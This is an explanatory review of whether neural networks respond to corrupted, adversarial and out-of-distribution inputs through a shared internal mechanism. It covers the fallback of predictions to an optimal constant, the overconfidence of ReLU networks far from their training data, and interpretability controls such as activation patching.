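# Whether neural networks respond to different perturbations and unfamiliar inputs in one shared way

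## What a shared, non-specific response would be

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Networks tend to do well on inputs that resemble those examples and worse on others. Researchers study these failures under many names, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that even closely related problems of this kind have been studied in isolation. That leaves open whether the failures have anything in common inside the network.

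An image classifier trained on photographs of a thousand kinds of thing, including dogs, might be given four unusual images. The first is a dark, grainy photograph of a dog. The second is a sharp photograph of a dog with its pixel values altered too slightly for the eye to notice, but in a way that makes the classifier output "ostrich". The third is a pencil drawing of a dog, and the fourth is a photograph of an animal outside the thousand classes, so every available label is wrong. The classifier might fail on each image for an unrelated reason, or all four might trigger the same internal change, one that any sufficiently unusual input would trigger.

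The idea of such a non-specific response comes from stress biology. Kovalenko and Sornette (2012) recount in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems* that Hans Selye observed the same symptoms in animals exposed to many different substances and other disturbances. Kovalenko and Sornette use "stressor" only for the outside force and "stress" only for the internal reaction to it.

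### What the network computes

Each layer of a classifier takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds a list of constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, write this as σ(Wφ(x) + b), where φ(x) is the list of numbers that reaches the layer when the classifier's input is x, W is the table of weights, b is the list of biases, and σ is the non-linear function. After training, W and b are fixed, so only φ(x) changes with the input.

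A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input, and together they form the network's internal representation of that input. Treated as a vector, they have a direction and a length. The length, called the feature norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared activations, so activations of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5. The norm roughly measures how strongly the input activates the layer.

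The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into shares that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 become 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent. Logits of 14, 11 and 10 become the same shares, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Halving the original logits to 2, 0.5 and 0 lowers the top share to 73.6 per cent without changing the order of the classes. So a classifier can lose confidence simply because its logits are scaled down, even if no part of it is devoted to estimating confidence.

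Most language models use a design called the transformer, which handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has its own running vector, called the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token, and each layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a vector that a researcher adds halfway through the network is available to all later layers.

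### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation, in what follows, is any change to a network's input or to its internal activations that takes it away from normal operation.

The grainy photograph is a corrupted input, which means that noise, blur, weather or compression has degraded it in a way that doesn't depend on the network that will process it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the usual test set for such inputs in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images.

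The "ostrich" photograph is an adversarial input, an image altered on purpose to make the network misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image x and a wrong label, they used optimisation to search for the smallest change r that made the network assign that label to x + r. Their examples include varied pictures that AlexNet, a well-known classifier, labelled correctly before the change and as ostriches after it. The average distortion was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

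Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish the two kinds as an average case and a worst case. Robustness to corruption is the classifier's expected accuracy over a range of corruptions, weighted by how often they occur in the world. Adversarial robustness is its accuracy under the most damaging change δ within a small budget, ‖δ‖ < b, which the attacker tailors to that classifier. A network can therefore be robust to corruption on average but have very low adversarial robustness.

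The drawing and the unknown animal are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning they are unlike the inputs in training. Yang and colleagues distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct labels stay valid, so a drawing of a dog should still be labeled "dog". In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built a test set of such inputs, ImageNet-Sketch, with 50 black-and-white drawings for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In semantic shift, the class is new, and the network would do best to give no label.

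These categories overlap. Yang and colleagues list adversarial examples under covariate shift, and a grainy photograph would fit there just as well. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that even within one type of shift, the right response may be to clean the input, discard it or retrain the network. A single response would suit that range of problems poorly, which is some reason to doubt that training would produce one.

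Finally, a researcher can change the activations directly without changing the input. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, does this with concept injection. In one case, he recorded a model's activations on a text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text to get a vector for "all caps". He then added that vector to the residual stream while the model processed an ordinary prompt.

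### Three grades of claim

The claim that networks respond to disturbance in a shared way can mean at least three things, and they need very different evidence. The labels below are specific to this report.

A **common outcome** means that different perturbations lead to similar outputs or measurements, even if by different routes. To show one, an experimenter picks a quantity, such as softmax confidence or the feature norm in a late layer, applies several kinds of perturbation at increasing strength, and finds that the quantity moves the same way each time. One well-documented kind of perturbation that moves it the other way refutes the general claim, though a narrower claim may survive. For example, adversarial images count against the claim that confidence falls on unusual inputs, because networks often misclassify them with high confidence. New classes also count against it, since Yang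 and colleagues describe classifiers that put unknown objects into known categories with high confidence. The choice of measurement matters too, because nearly every perturbation changes the output in some way, and showing only that would tell us little.

A **common pathway** means that different perturbations act through the same internal component, such as a layer, a group of units, or a direction in the space of activations. Showing this requires changing the component and seeing the response change for every kind of perturbation the claim covers, because a component's activity can track the response without causing it. If blocking the component removes the effect of blur but not that of an adversarial change, there are at least two pathways. A classifier's final layer is a common pathway only in a trivial sense. Everything the classifier does passes through that layer, so tampering with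 it will alter the response to any perturbation, along with every ordinary classification. Blocking an interesting common pathway should leave most normal behaviour alone.

A **regulated response** is a common pathway that disturbance switches on and that helps the system cope. This adds two independent conditions. The pathway must be inactive, or clearly less active, on ordinary inputs, and disabling it must make results worse on disturbed ones, through more errors, fewer appropriate refusals, or activations that drift further from their normal range. If disabling it changes nothing or improves the results, the pathway may be a symptom of the disturbance or part of the damage. Any claim that it helps must also specify the goal, because returning the right label and declining to return any label are both ways of coping, and an input that calls for one may not call for the other.

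### The lost-signal confound

Much of the apparent evidence for a shared response has a more mundane explanation. Different perturbations can produce the same output because each one removes the signal the network normally uses. Similarly, a radio that loses its station produces the same hiss whether it is in a tunnel, out of the transmitter's range or has a broken aerial, even though it has no mechanism for responding to any of these causes.

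The arithmetic of a layer allows the same thing. In Wφ(x) + b, only Wφ(x) depends on the input. As it shrinks, the biases, which are identical for all inputs, make up more of the result. Suppose a classifier with the three classes cat, dog and bird has final biases of 0.5, 0 and 0. A clear picture of a cat contributes 6, 0 and 0 to the logits, and softmax gives "cat" a probability of 99.7 per cent. A clear picture of a dog contributes 0, 6 and 0, and "dog" has a probability of 99.3 per cent. Shrinking both contributions to a hundredth of their size makes the two outputs nearly the same, with probabilities of 47, 27 and 27 per cent for the cat picture and 44, 29 and 27 per cent for the dog picture.

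Real networks show signs of this. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce smaller features in the later layers, so constants dominate the output, which often drifts towards the best single answer the network could give without using the input. They report exceptions, including adversarial inputs. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, likewise found larger features for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, in both a general image set and a fine-grained set of bird images. They think this explains why detection methods that are sensitive to feature size did best in their comparison. One of these methods keeps the magnitude information by using the largest logit without applying softmax.

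So a useful alarm can be based on the loss of a signal. This makes the confound easy to miss, because the outcome is common and measurable, and may even be convenient when the constant answer is cautious. None of this requires a component that disturbance switches on, because the biases were already present.

Two quick checks can suggest, but not settle, whether a supposed response is real. An experimenter can feed in a blank grey image and see whether the supposed response resembles the network's output for an input with no content. They can also rescale the shrunken activations to their usual length and see whether the shared output disappears. But a blank image is an unusual input, so a real detector should react to it too, and a regulated response might work by turning activations down, so rescaling could remove it as well.

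### Controls that separate the explanations

Perturbations should match in size before anyone compares their effects, or differences caused by size will seem to come from the type of perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues give an example from networks trained on handwritten digits. For two small networks, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in either. At size 1.0, the noise made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51 per cent of them right.

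Shifts cannot all be matched by pixel distance, because the drawing of a dog and the unknown animal have no original photographs to subtract from them. Kang and colleagues use a measure that works for any kind of shift. They train a small separate model to tell the training images from the test images and use its average certainty as a score, from 0.5 for indistinguishable sets to 1 for perfectly separable ones. This score measures how recognisable the shift is, which may differ from how much it disturbs the network under study.

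The size of a perturbation does not explain the digit results by itself, because its direction also matters. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts with a single unit that computes the weighted sum wᵀx. Adding a change η to the input moves the sum by wᵀη. If every element of η has size ε and the same sign as its weight, the contributions add up to εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. With 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and changes of 0.01, the sum moves by 10. If the same changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, so the expected total is zero and a typical total is about 0.1 in size.

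Random directions are therefore a useful control. If a network reacts to disturbance itself, a random vector of the same length should cause the same reaction. If only a meaningful vector does, the network is reacting to content. Lindsey ran this comparison when he asked models whether they detected an injected thought. With concept vectors at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. Random vectors had to be longer before the model noticed anything, and even then it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. Lindsey also injected the same concepts before unrelated yes-or-no questions that the model normally answers with no. It did not answer "yes" more often, so the vectors were not just pushing it towards agreement.

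Another safeguard is to test the effect on a kind of perturbation that was not used to find it. For example, if a direction in the activations separates clean photographs from blurred and noisy ones, it may encode disturbance in general or the loss of fine detail. Testing it on drawings and adversarial images would help distinguish these possibilities. There is good reason to expect that it will not generalize, because Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which tuning a network on one type of blur did not generalize to other blurs. They discourage training on the corruptions in their benchmark for the same reason.

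To test any claim about a pathway, the experimenter eventually has to intervene. The standard tool is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a language model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to produce the change. If the output doesn't shift, the information lies elsewhere.

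*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that the direction of patching determines whether it tests sufficiency or necessity. To test a supposed common response, researchers can copy the suspect component's activations from a disturbed run into a normal one. If the response appears, the component is sufficient to produce it. They can also copy the component's normal activations into the disturbed run, and if the response disappears, the component was necessary. A common pathway should pass both tests for the grainy photograph, the adversarial photograph, the drawing and the unknown animal.

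A single successful patch is still weak evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for evidence that patching restores a behaviour, that removing the component destroys it, and that the effect holds on examples not used to find it. Failure is also ambiguous, since a redundant circuit may take over when the first is blocked. Pasting activations from one run into another can also create an internal state that no ordinary input would produce. This is itself a perturbation, so an experiment meant to reveal the network's response to disturbance may trigger such a response. Patching unrelated components in the same way shows how much of the effect comes from the patching itself.

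## How predictions fall back to a constant on unfamiliar inputs

When features shrink, the biases take over a layer's output, but they could in principle favour any class. In 2023, Kang and colleagues proposed that the network usually falls back to the prediction that would be best if it had to give the same one for every input. They call this the optimal constant solution (OCS). They hypothesised that predictions move towards the OCS as inputs become less like the training data, at least when each input consists of many numbers, as an image does. They meant this as a tendency with exceptions, and the version they presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2023 was titled *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*.

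### The best prediction without the input

Take a training set of N examples, where yᵢ is the correct label of example i, and a loss function L that measures how bad a prediction is. The OCS is

f\* = arg min over f of (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ).

The OCS is a single output f used for every input, whereas ordinary training allows the prediction to vary with the input. The inputs do not appear in the formula, so the OCS depends only on the labels and the loss. Changing the loss changes the OCS even if the images stay the same.

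Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is −log qₖ when the correct class is k and the network gave it probability qₖ. If class k makes up a share pₖ of the training set, a constant prediction q has an average loss of −Σ pₖ log qₖ. To minimize this loss while keeping the sum of the probabilities at one, we add the term λ(Σ qₖ − 1) and set the derivative with respect to each qₖ to zero. This gives qₖ = pₖ/λ, and since the p's and the q's both add up to one, λ must be 1. The best constant prediction is therefore the list of class frequencies, which a network can produce with logits of log pₖ.

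Squared error, (f − y)², is a common loss when the label is a number. For a constant prediction f, the derivative of the average loss is 2(f − ȳ), where ȳ is the mean label. This is zero when f = ȳ, so the optimal constant solution (OCS) is the mean label.

With the Gaussian likelihood loss, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which expresses its uncertainty. Ignoring constant terms and factors, the loss is log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ². The best constant μ is again the mean label. If the labels have variance v, the average loss is then log σ² + v/σ², which is smallest when σ² = v. For four people aged 20, 30, 40 and 70, the OCS is 40 under squared error, and a mean of 40 with a standard deviation of about 18.7 under the Gaussian loss.

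Suppose a small classifier has three classes with training frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and its final biases are the logarithms of those frequencies. A clear picture of the third class adds 5 to the third logit. The table shows how the output falls back to the OCS as that signal weakens. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the OCS, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

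| Signal on the third logit | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Divergence from the OCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

The top label changes when the signal falls below log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92, which is 18 per cent of its full strength. Below that, the classifier outputs class 1 because it was the most common class in training.

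### Eight datasets and three losses

To test the hypothesis, Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and evaluated them on nine kinds of shifted data. They used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, for images and DistilBERT, a compact transformer, for text.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small photographs in ten classes | The same kind of images with synthetic corruptions | ResNet20 |
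| ImageNet, cut to 200 classes | Sketches, and separately other artistic renditions | ResNet50 |
| OfficeHome, product images | Photographs, clip art and art | ResNet50 |
| BREEDS living-17 | The same classes, but different subclasses | ResNet18 |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | The same classes, but different subclasses | ResNet18 |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users | DistilBERT |
| Skin lesion images | Patients from other countries | ResNet34 |
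| UTKFace, faces labelled with age | Blurred faces | VGG-style network |

They used cross-entropy for ordinary classification and the Gaussian loss for the two datasets with numerical labels. They used squared error to train networks to predict the reward for each possible answer in a task where the network could also give no answer.

For each shifted dataset, Kang and colleagues measured the size of the shift using the score described earlier, which they call the OOD score. It reflects how well a separate model can tell the test set from the training set. For images, that model was a linear classifier on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and for text it was a DistilBERT classifier. They also measured the average distance between the network's outputs and the OCS, using KL divergence for the cross-entropy and Gaussian models and squared distance for the reward models.

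Over five training runs per model, outputs moved closer to the optimal constant solution (OCS) as the inputs' out-of-distribution score rose. The trend held fairly consistently across losses, architectures, images and text, and types of shift, but outputs moved away from the OCS on adversarial digits and on faces with one type of pixel noise.

When all classes are equally common, the cross-entropy results can't distinguish a return to the OCS from logits shrinking towards zero, because both give every class the same probability. The Gaussian models provide stronger evidence for the OCS. Their predicted variance grew as the shift increased, as the hypothesis predicts, whereas shrinking outputs would have given a smaller variance.

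A model can do well on a test set with a high OOD score. For example, a test set of only black dogs would get a high score if the training set had dogs of every colour, but a dog classifier might do perfectly well on it. Kang and colleagues also warn that the distance to the OCS is informative only when the datasets have similar mixes of labels. In the three-class example, a fully confident prediction has a divergence of log 2 (0.69) if it is for class 1 and log 5 (1.61) if it is for class 3. A test set with more of class 1 would therefore look closer to the OCS even if the predictions were just as confident.

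The Amazon result calls for particular caution because Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews from new users that the model had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection would bring the outputs closer to the class frequencies even without a real shift.

### How the signal shrinks

According to Kang and colleagues, predictions fall back to a constant because unfamiliar inputs lose their influence on the later layers, and the constants that remain happen to produce an output close to the optimal constant solution (OCS).

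A weight matrix stretches activation vectors a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. For example, a unit with weights of 4 and 0.1 turns activations of (5, 0) into 4 × 5 = 20. Activations of (3, 4) have the same length but give only 12.4, and activations of (0, 5) give 0.5. So an input can produce long activation vectors and still have little effect on the next layer, if they point in directions that layer's weights hardly stretch.

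In trained networks, the activations for training inputs tend to occupy the same few dimensions as the directions that a layer's weights stretch most, known as the top singular vectors. Kang and colleagues tested whether activations for unfamiliar inputs fall outside these dimensions by computing what fraction of their squared length lay along the top singular vectors. The fraction fell as they rotated handwritten digits further or added more noise to CIFAR10 images.

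They also compared the average squared length of Wφ(x), the input-dependent part of a layer, for shifted and ordinary images. In the later layers, it fell steadily as the shift grew, and it fell more with each successive layer. Losses compound across layers, so if each of four layers passes on only 60 per cent as much signal for an unfamiliar input as for a familiar one, about 13 per cent is left at the end. In the three-class example, that is enough to change the top label.

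For the second part, Kang and colleagues calculated what the network would output if no signal reached one of its last layers. They replaced Wφ(x) + b with b alone and ran the remaining layers as usual. The output was close to the OCS for both a cross-entropy model and a reward model.

The same patterns appeared in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and artistic renditions, and in digit and CIFAR10 networks with no normalization, batch normalization or layer normalization. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so its output vectors have a standard length, apart from any learned rescaling. If weights come directly after it, the signal can still shrink, but mainly because the vectors align poorly with those weights.

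Removing the signal entirely is an intervention, and it shows that losing the signal is enough to produce roughly the right constant. The measurements of length and direction are only correlational, and Kang and colleagues don't report a test that rescaled the shrunken signal to its usual length.

It is also not obvious that the biases should encode the OCS. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the average loss with respect to the final bias of class k is the average predicted probability of class k minus the frequency of that class in the training set. When training brings this derivative to zero, the predictions match the class frequencies on average over the training set. But those predictions include the signal from the inputs, so the condition doesn't determine what the network would output without that signal. A network with a strong enough signal could fit the training set with quite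 different biases.

### What the theory proves

Kang and colleagues give a partial mathematical account for a simplified type of network. It has L layers, no biases, and a ReLU function between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a positive number α multiplies its output by a power of α. The network outputs one number, f(x), and its sign predicts the label y, which is either +1 or −1. Inputs have a length of at most 1, the loss is exp(−y f(x)), and training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

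The first result concerns familiar inputs. The margin of an example is y f(x), which is positive when the classification is correct. If the network fits every training example with a margin of at least γ, and there is enough training data, then the average feature norm at every layer is at least roughly γ/C₀. The constant C₀ limits how much the layers together can stretch a vector, so a large output requires a sufficiently long vector at every earlier layer.

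The main theorem concerns unfamiliar inputs and builds on earlier work on the solutions that gradient flow favours. In these networks, gradient flow tends towards small weights that still classify every training example with a sufficient margin. Suppose a small network can already fit the data. A deeper and wider network trained on the same data then ends up with weight matrices that are almost rank one, which means that each responds to little more than a single direction. If the features of unfamiliar inputs have, at any one layer, an average component of at most ε along that layer's direction, the average size of the output is at most about

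C₀(ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L+1)/L)),

where C₂ is another constant.

The second term in the brackets approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, so this bound does not imply that the output goes to zero, even when ε is zero. An intermediate step of the proof has a tighter term that does go to zero with depth, so it fits the intended conclusion better than the final statement does. The proof also assumes that training reaches the best possible solution of the small-weights problem, while the earlier results guarantee only a stationary point, where small changes to the weights bring no first-order improvement.

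The theorem applies only if unfamiliar features miss the favoured direction, and even a tight bound would not show that they do. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that they usually miss it, because training never adjusts the network on such inputs. This is plausible for a rotated digit, but much less so for an input that an attacker has optimised to have a large effect.

Kang and colleagues add a bias b to the final output and show that it has the same sign as the sum of the margin points' labels, where margin points are the training examples with the smallest margin. If a share p of all training labels is +1, the optimal constant solution (OCS) for this loss is b = ½ log(p/(1−p)), or 0.42 when p is 0.7. The bias therefore has the same sign as the OCS if the margin points have the same majority class as the training set. If the rarer class is harder and supplies most of the margin points, the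 signs are opposite. The result doesn't determine the size of the bias, which keeps growing during training.

Rotation, noise, blur, sketches and unfamiliar subclasses tend to move outputs towards the same constant. The experiments support a passive explanation, in which signal is lost gradually over many layers and no separate mechanism switches on when an input is unusual. Researchers therefore couldn't remove the response by blocking a single component.

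### When the fallback is cautious

Kang and colleagues used the OCS to make networks decline to answer when they were likely to be wrong. In their task, a network gets a reward of +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. They trained one network with squared error to predict the reward for every option, and chose the option with the highest predicted reward.

With ten equally common classes, always picking the same class is right one time in ten, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. Abstaining always earns 0. These averages are the OCS, so a network that falls back to it will abstain. A partial shift towards the OCS can be enough. Suppose noise moves all the predicted rewards for a picture of a car a fraction t of the way from their ideal values to the OCS. The predicted reward for "car" is then 1 − 4.5t, so the network abstains once t exceeds about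 0.22.

Kang and colleagues compared this reward-predicting network with a standard cross-entropy classifier on CIFAR10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets. All methods earned similar rewards on ordinary data. As the inputs became less like the training data, the reward-predicting network abstained more often and its advantage over the classifier grew. The classifier almost never abstained, because the correct answer during its training was always one of the classes.

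This comparison does not show that reward prediction is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues also tested a third method, an oracle that used the shifted test data to correct a classifier's overall confidence and abstained when the top probability fell below a threshold. The best threshold with these rewards is 0.8, because answering with probability p of being right earns 5p − 4 on average. The oracle also abstained more as the shift grew. A classifier's outputs can therefore support abstention if the decision rule uses the drop in confidence, though the oracle had access to test data that would not be available in practice. Kang and colleagues say their own method is probably not the best available.

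Whether the fallback is cautious depends on the loss, the labels and the rule that turns outputs into actions. Even in this task, if one class made up more than 80 per cent of the training images, always naming it would earn an average reward above zero, so the network would fall back to naming that class instead of abstaining. A medical classifier trained on scans of which 95 per cent were healthy would have an OCS of 95 per cent "healthy", and could then confidently label an unreadable scan healthy.

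Squared error has a related problem when the network predicts an ordinary quantity such as age. For an unrecognisable face, the network would return something close to the average age, with no measure of uncertainty. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that such a fallback is in some respects more dangerous than an output that grows without limit, because a plausible middling value attracts less suspicion. They did not test this claim, but it is a good reason not to treat the OCS as safe by default.

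### Work since 2023

Later research has mostly clarified when to expect a constant. Rocha and colleagues accept the result of Kang and colleagues as an exception to the view that networks diverge far from their training data. In their account, the networks that diverge are those that predict unbounded numbers from low-dimensional inputs without normalization. Softmax outputs cannot diverge because they always add up to one. Normalization also limits the size of the activations.

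Rocha and colleagues trained 15 small networks to compute x² from values of x between −3 and 3. Fourteen of them diverged on both sides of that range. The other fell back to a constant for very negative x, because every hidden unit had a positive input weight and so went to zero, leaving only the output bias. The OCS for this task is 3, the average of x² over the training range, but the bias doesn't have to be 3 for this to happen. Evidence that a network falls back to a constant is therefore not enough to show that the constant is the OCS.

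A bounded output is an even weaker property. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide networks, which are easier to analyse. They proved that a single layer normalization anywhere in such a network keeps its output, averaged over random initialisations, within a fixed bound for any input. Without layer normalization, some training sets make the output grow without limit.

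An experiment with real proteins by Ziomek and colleagues shows how bounded outputs differ from reverting to the OCS. They trained networks on smaller proteins and tested them on larger ones, using nine measured features to predict a quantity that describes the protein's structure. On the larger proteins, networks with layer normalization reached an R² of 0.50, against 0.31 for a standard network. R² is the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for, and a constant prediction cannot score above zero. The normalized networks' outputs, though bounded, therefore still carried useful information about the input.

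Ziomek and colleagues also suggest why high-dimensional inputs might lead to a constant prediction. In the infinitely wide limit, a trained network's average prediction is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training examples, measured by a function called the neural tangent kernel. Their analysis suggests that in very high dimensions this function is nearly constant over a large region of unfamiliar inputs. Inputs in that region would all be about equally similar to every training example, so they would get about the same prediction. This explains why the predictions would be nearly constant, but by itself it doesn't explain why the constant should be the OCS.

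In a small experiment, *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) uses a related similarity measure, based on the network's gradients, to compare handwritten digits with letters that the network had not seen in training. Digits of the same class were highly similar to one another, while the letters had uniformly low similarity to digits of every class. One would expect this if little class-specific signal gets through, though the experiment did not compare the network's outputs with the OCS.

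The largest gap in the evidence is that, as of October 2026, no study appears to have directly replicated the result on current large language models, which have far more weights than the tens of millions in ResNet50 and DistilBERT. The closest evidence comes from language models answering questions whose answers they haven't learned. The OCS of a language model is also harder to identify. For a model trained only to predict the next token, it would be the frequency of each token in the training text, which would be a poor answer to any question. Later training on questions and answers adds other labels and often other losses, so a test on a modern chatbot would first have to establish which constant to look for.

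## When outputs grow instead of shrinking

An unfamiliar input can also strengthen the signal that reaches a network's last layer. In an extreme case, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU classifier nearly certain of one class, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

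### Why the output becomes a straight line

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each unit is either on or off for a given input. When the on-off pattern is fixed, every layer only multiplies and adds, so the whole network computes one affine function, Vx + c, where V is a table of weights and c is a list of constants. Inputs with the same pattern share V and c, and they fill a flat-sided, convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

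Multiplying an image x by a growing number α traces a ray, αx, through these regions. Each region is convex, so the ray can't return to one it has left. A finite network has finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one it never leaves, and from there on the output is exactly αVx + c. For example, suppose two hidden units receive 2α − 1 and 3 − α along some ray, and the network adds their outputs. Between α = 0.5 and α = 3, both units are on and the output is α + 2. For every α above 3, the second unit is off and the output is 2α − 1.

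In a classifier, each logit becomes such a straight line. The gap between two logits with different slopes then grows in proportion to α, and softmax depends only on the gaps. With two classes and logits of 2a and a, the gap is a and the confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which is 0.73 at a = 1, 0.993 at a = 5 and 0.99995 at a = 10. The constants in c eventually make no difference, because they stay the same size while the rest grows. In the fallback to the OCS, by contrast, the constants determine the output. Far enough along the ray, the network predicts the class whose logit rises fastest, and nothing in training makes that the right class.

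The theorem's one condition is that no two rows of V are identical in the final region. If all the units in some layer switch off along the ray, V is zero, so its rows are identical and the output is constant. Hein and colleagues consider this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, but it does happen in very small ones. One example, from regression, is the network in Rocha and colleagues' x² experiment that fell back to its output bias for very negative x.

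The result depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also studied radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), one for each training example xₗ. Every term approaches zero as x moves away from the data, so the logits do too, and the class probabilities become equal. ReLU networks have no term that measures distance from the data. Dividing their logits by a fixed temperature, a common way to correct overconfidence, doesn't prevent overconfidence far from the data, because the gap between the logits still grows.

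### Confidence on real images and on noise

Pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images. They measured what happens within the allowed range, using networks trained on four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), and small photographs in ten and a hundred classes (CIFAR10 and CIFAR100). The table gives the average probability of the top class.

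| Input | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the same dataset | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Images from other datasets | 0.49–0.82 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Smoothed random noise | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second and third rows, confidence is lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, which matches the direction of change described by Kang and colleagues. But it is still far above the OCS level. With ten equally common classes, the OCS gives each a probability of 0.10, while the CIFAR10 network's confidence averaged 0.83 on noise.

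For the fourth row, Hein and colleagues started from a noise image and changed each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to increase the network's confidence as much as possible. The resulting images looked no more like digits or photographs than the original noise did. So two patterns that are equally meaningless to a person can give quite different confidence, depending on how they line up with the network's weights.

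Hein and colleagues also tested the construction in their theorem by multiplying random images until confidence reached 99.9 per cent, and they always succeeded. The median factor was 1.5 for the digit network, 8.1 for CIFAR10, 9.9 for CIFAR100 and 28.1 for house numbers. When they clipped the scaled images back to the allowed range, confidence stayed above 95 per cent in at least 98.7 per cent of cases on every dataset. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88 per cent of the values in such an image to the maximum, leaving an almost blank white picture. An input that looks empty to a person can therefore still produce a strong signal, which complicates using a blank image to find out what a network does without a signal.

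Training can reduce confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but the effect varies with the kind of input. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise, including noise altered to raise confidence. In the CIFAR10 network, average confidence on altered noise fell from 1.00 to 0.11. On adversarial images, which were not part of the training, it fell to 0.63, and on photographs from CIFAR100 it stayed at 0.76. Multiplying an input by a large enough factor, with a median of 45, still brought the network to 99.9 per cent confidence.

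### How soon the line begins

The argument from regions shows that a ReLU network eventually becomes affine, but this could happen extremely far from the data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a stronger result for two-layer ReLU networks trained to predict a number with squared error, in the idealised limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. Along any direction v from the origin, the slope of the output between the points tv and (t + h)v approaches a constant β as t grows. The slope comes within ε of β once t is of the order of 1/ε, so halving the permitted error roughly doubles the distance needed.

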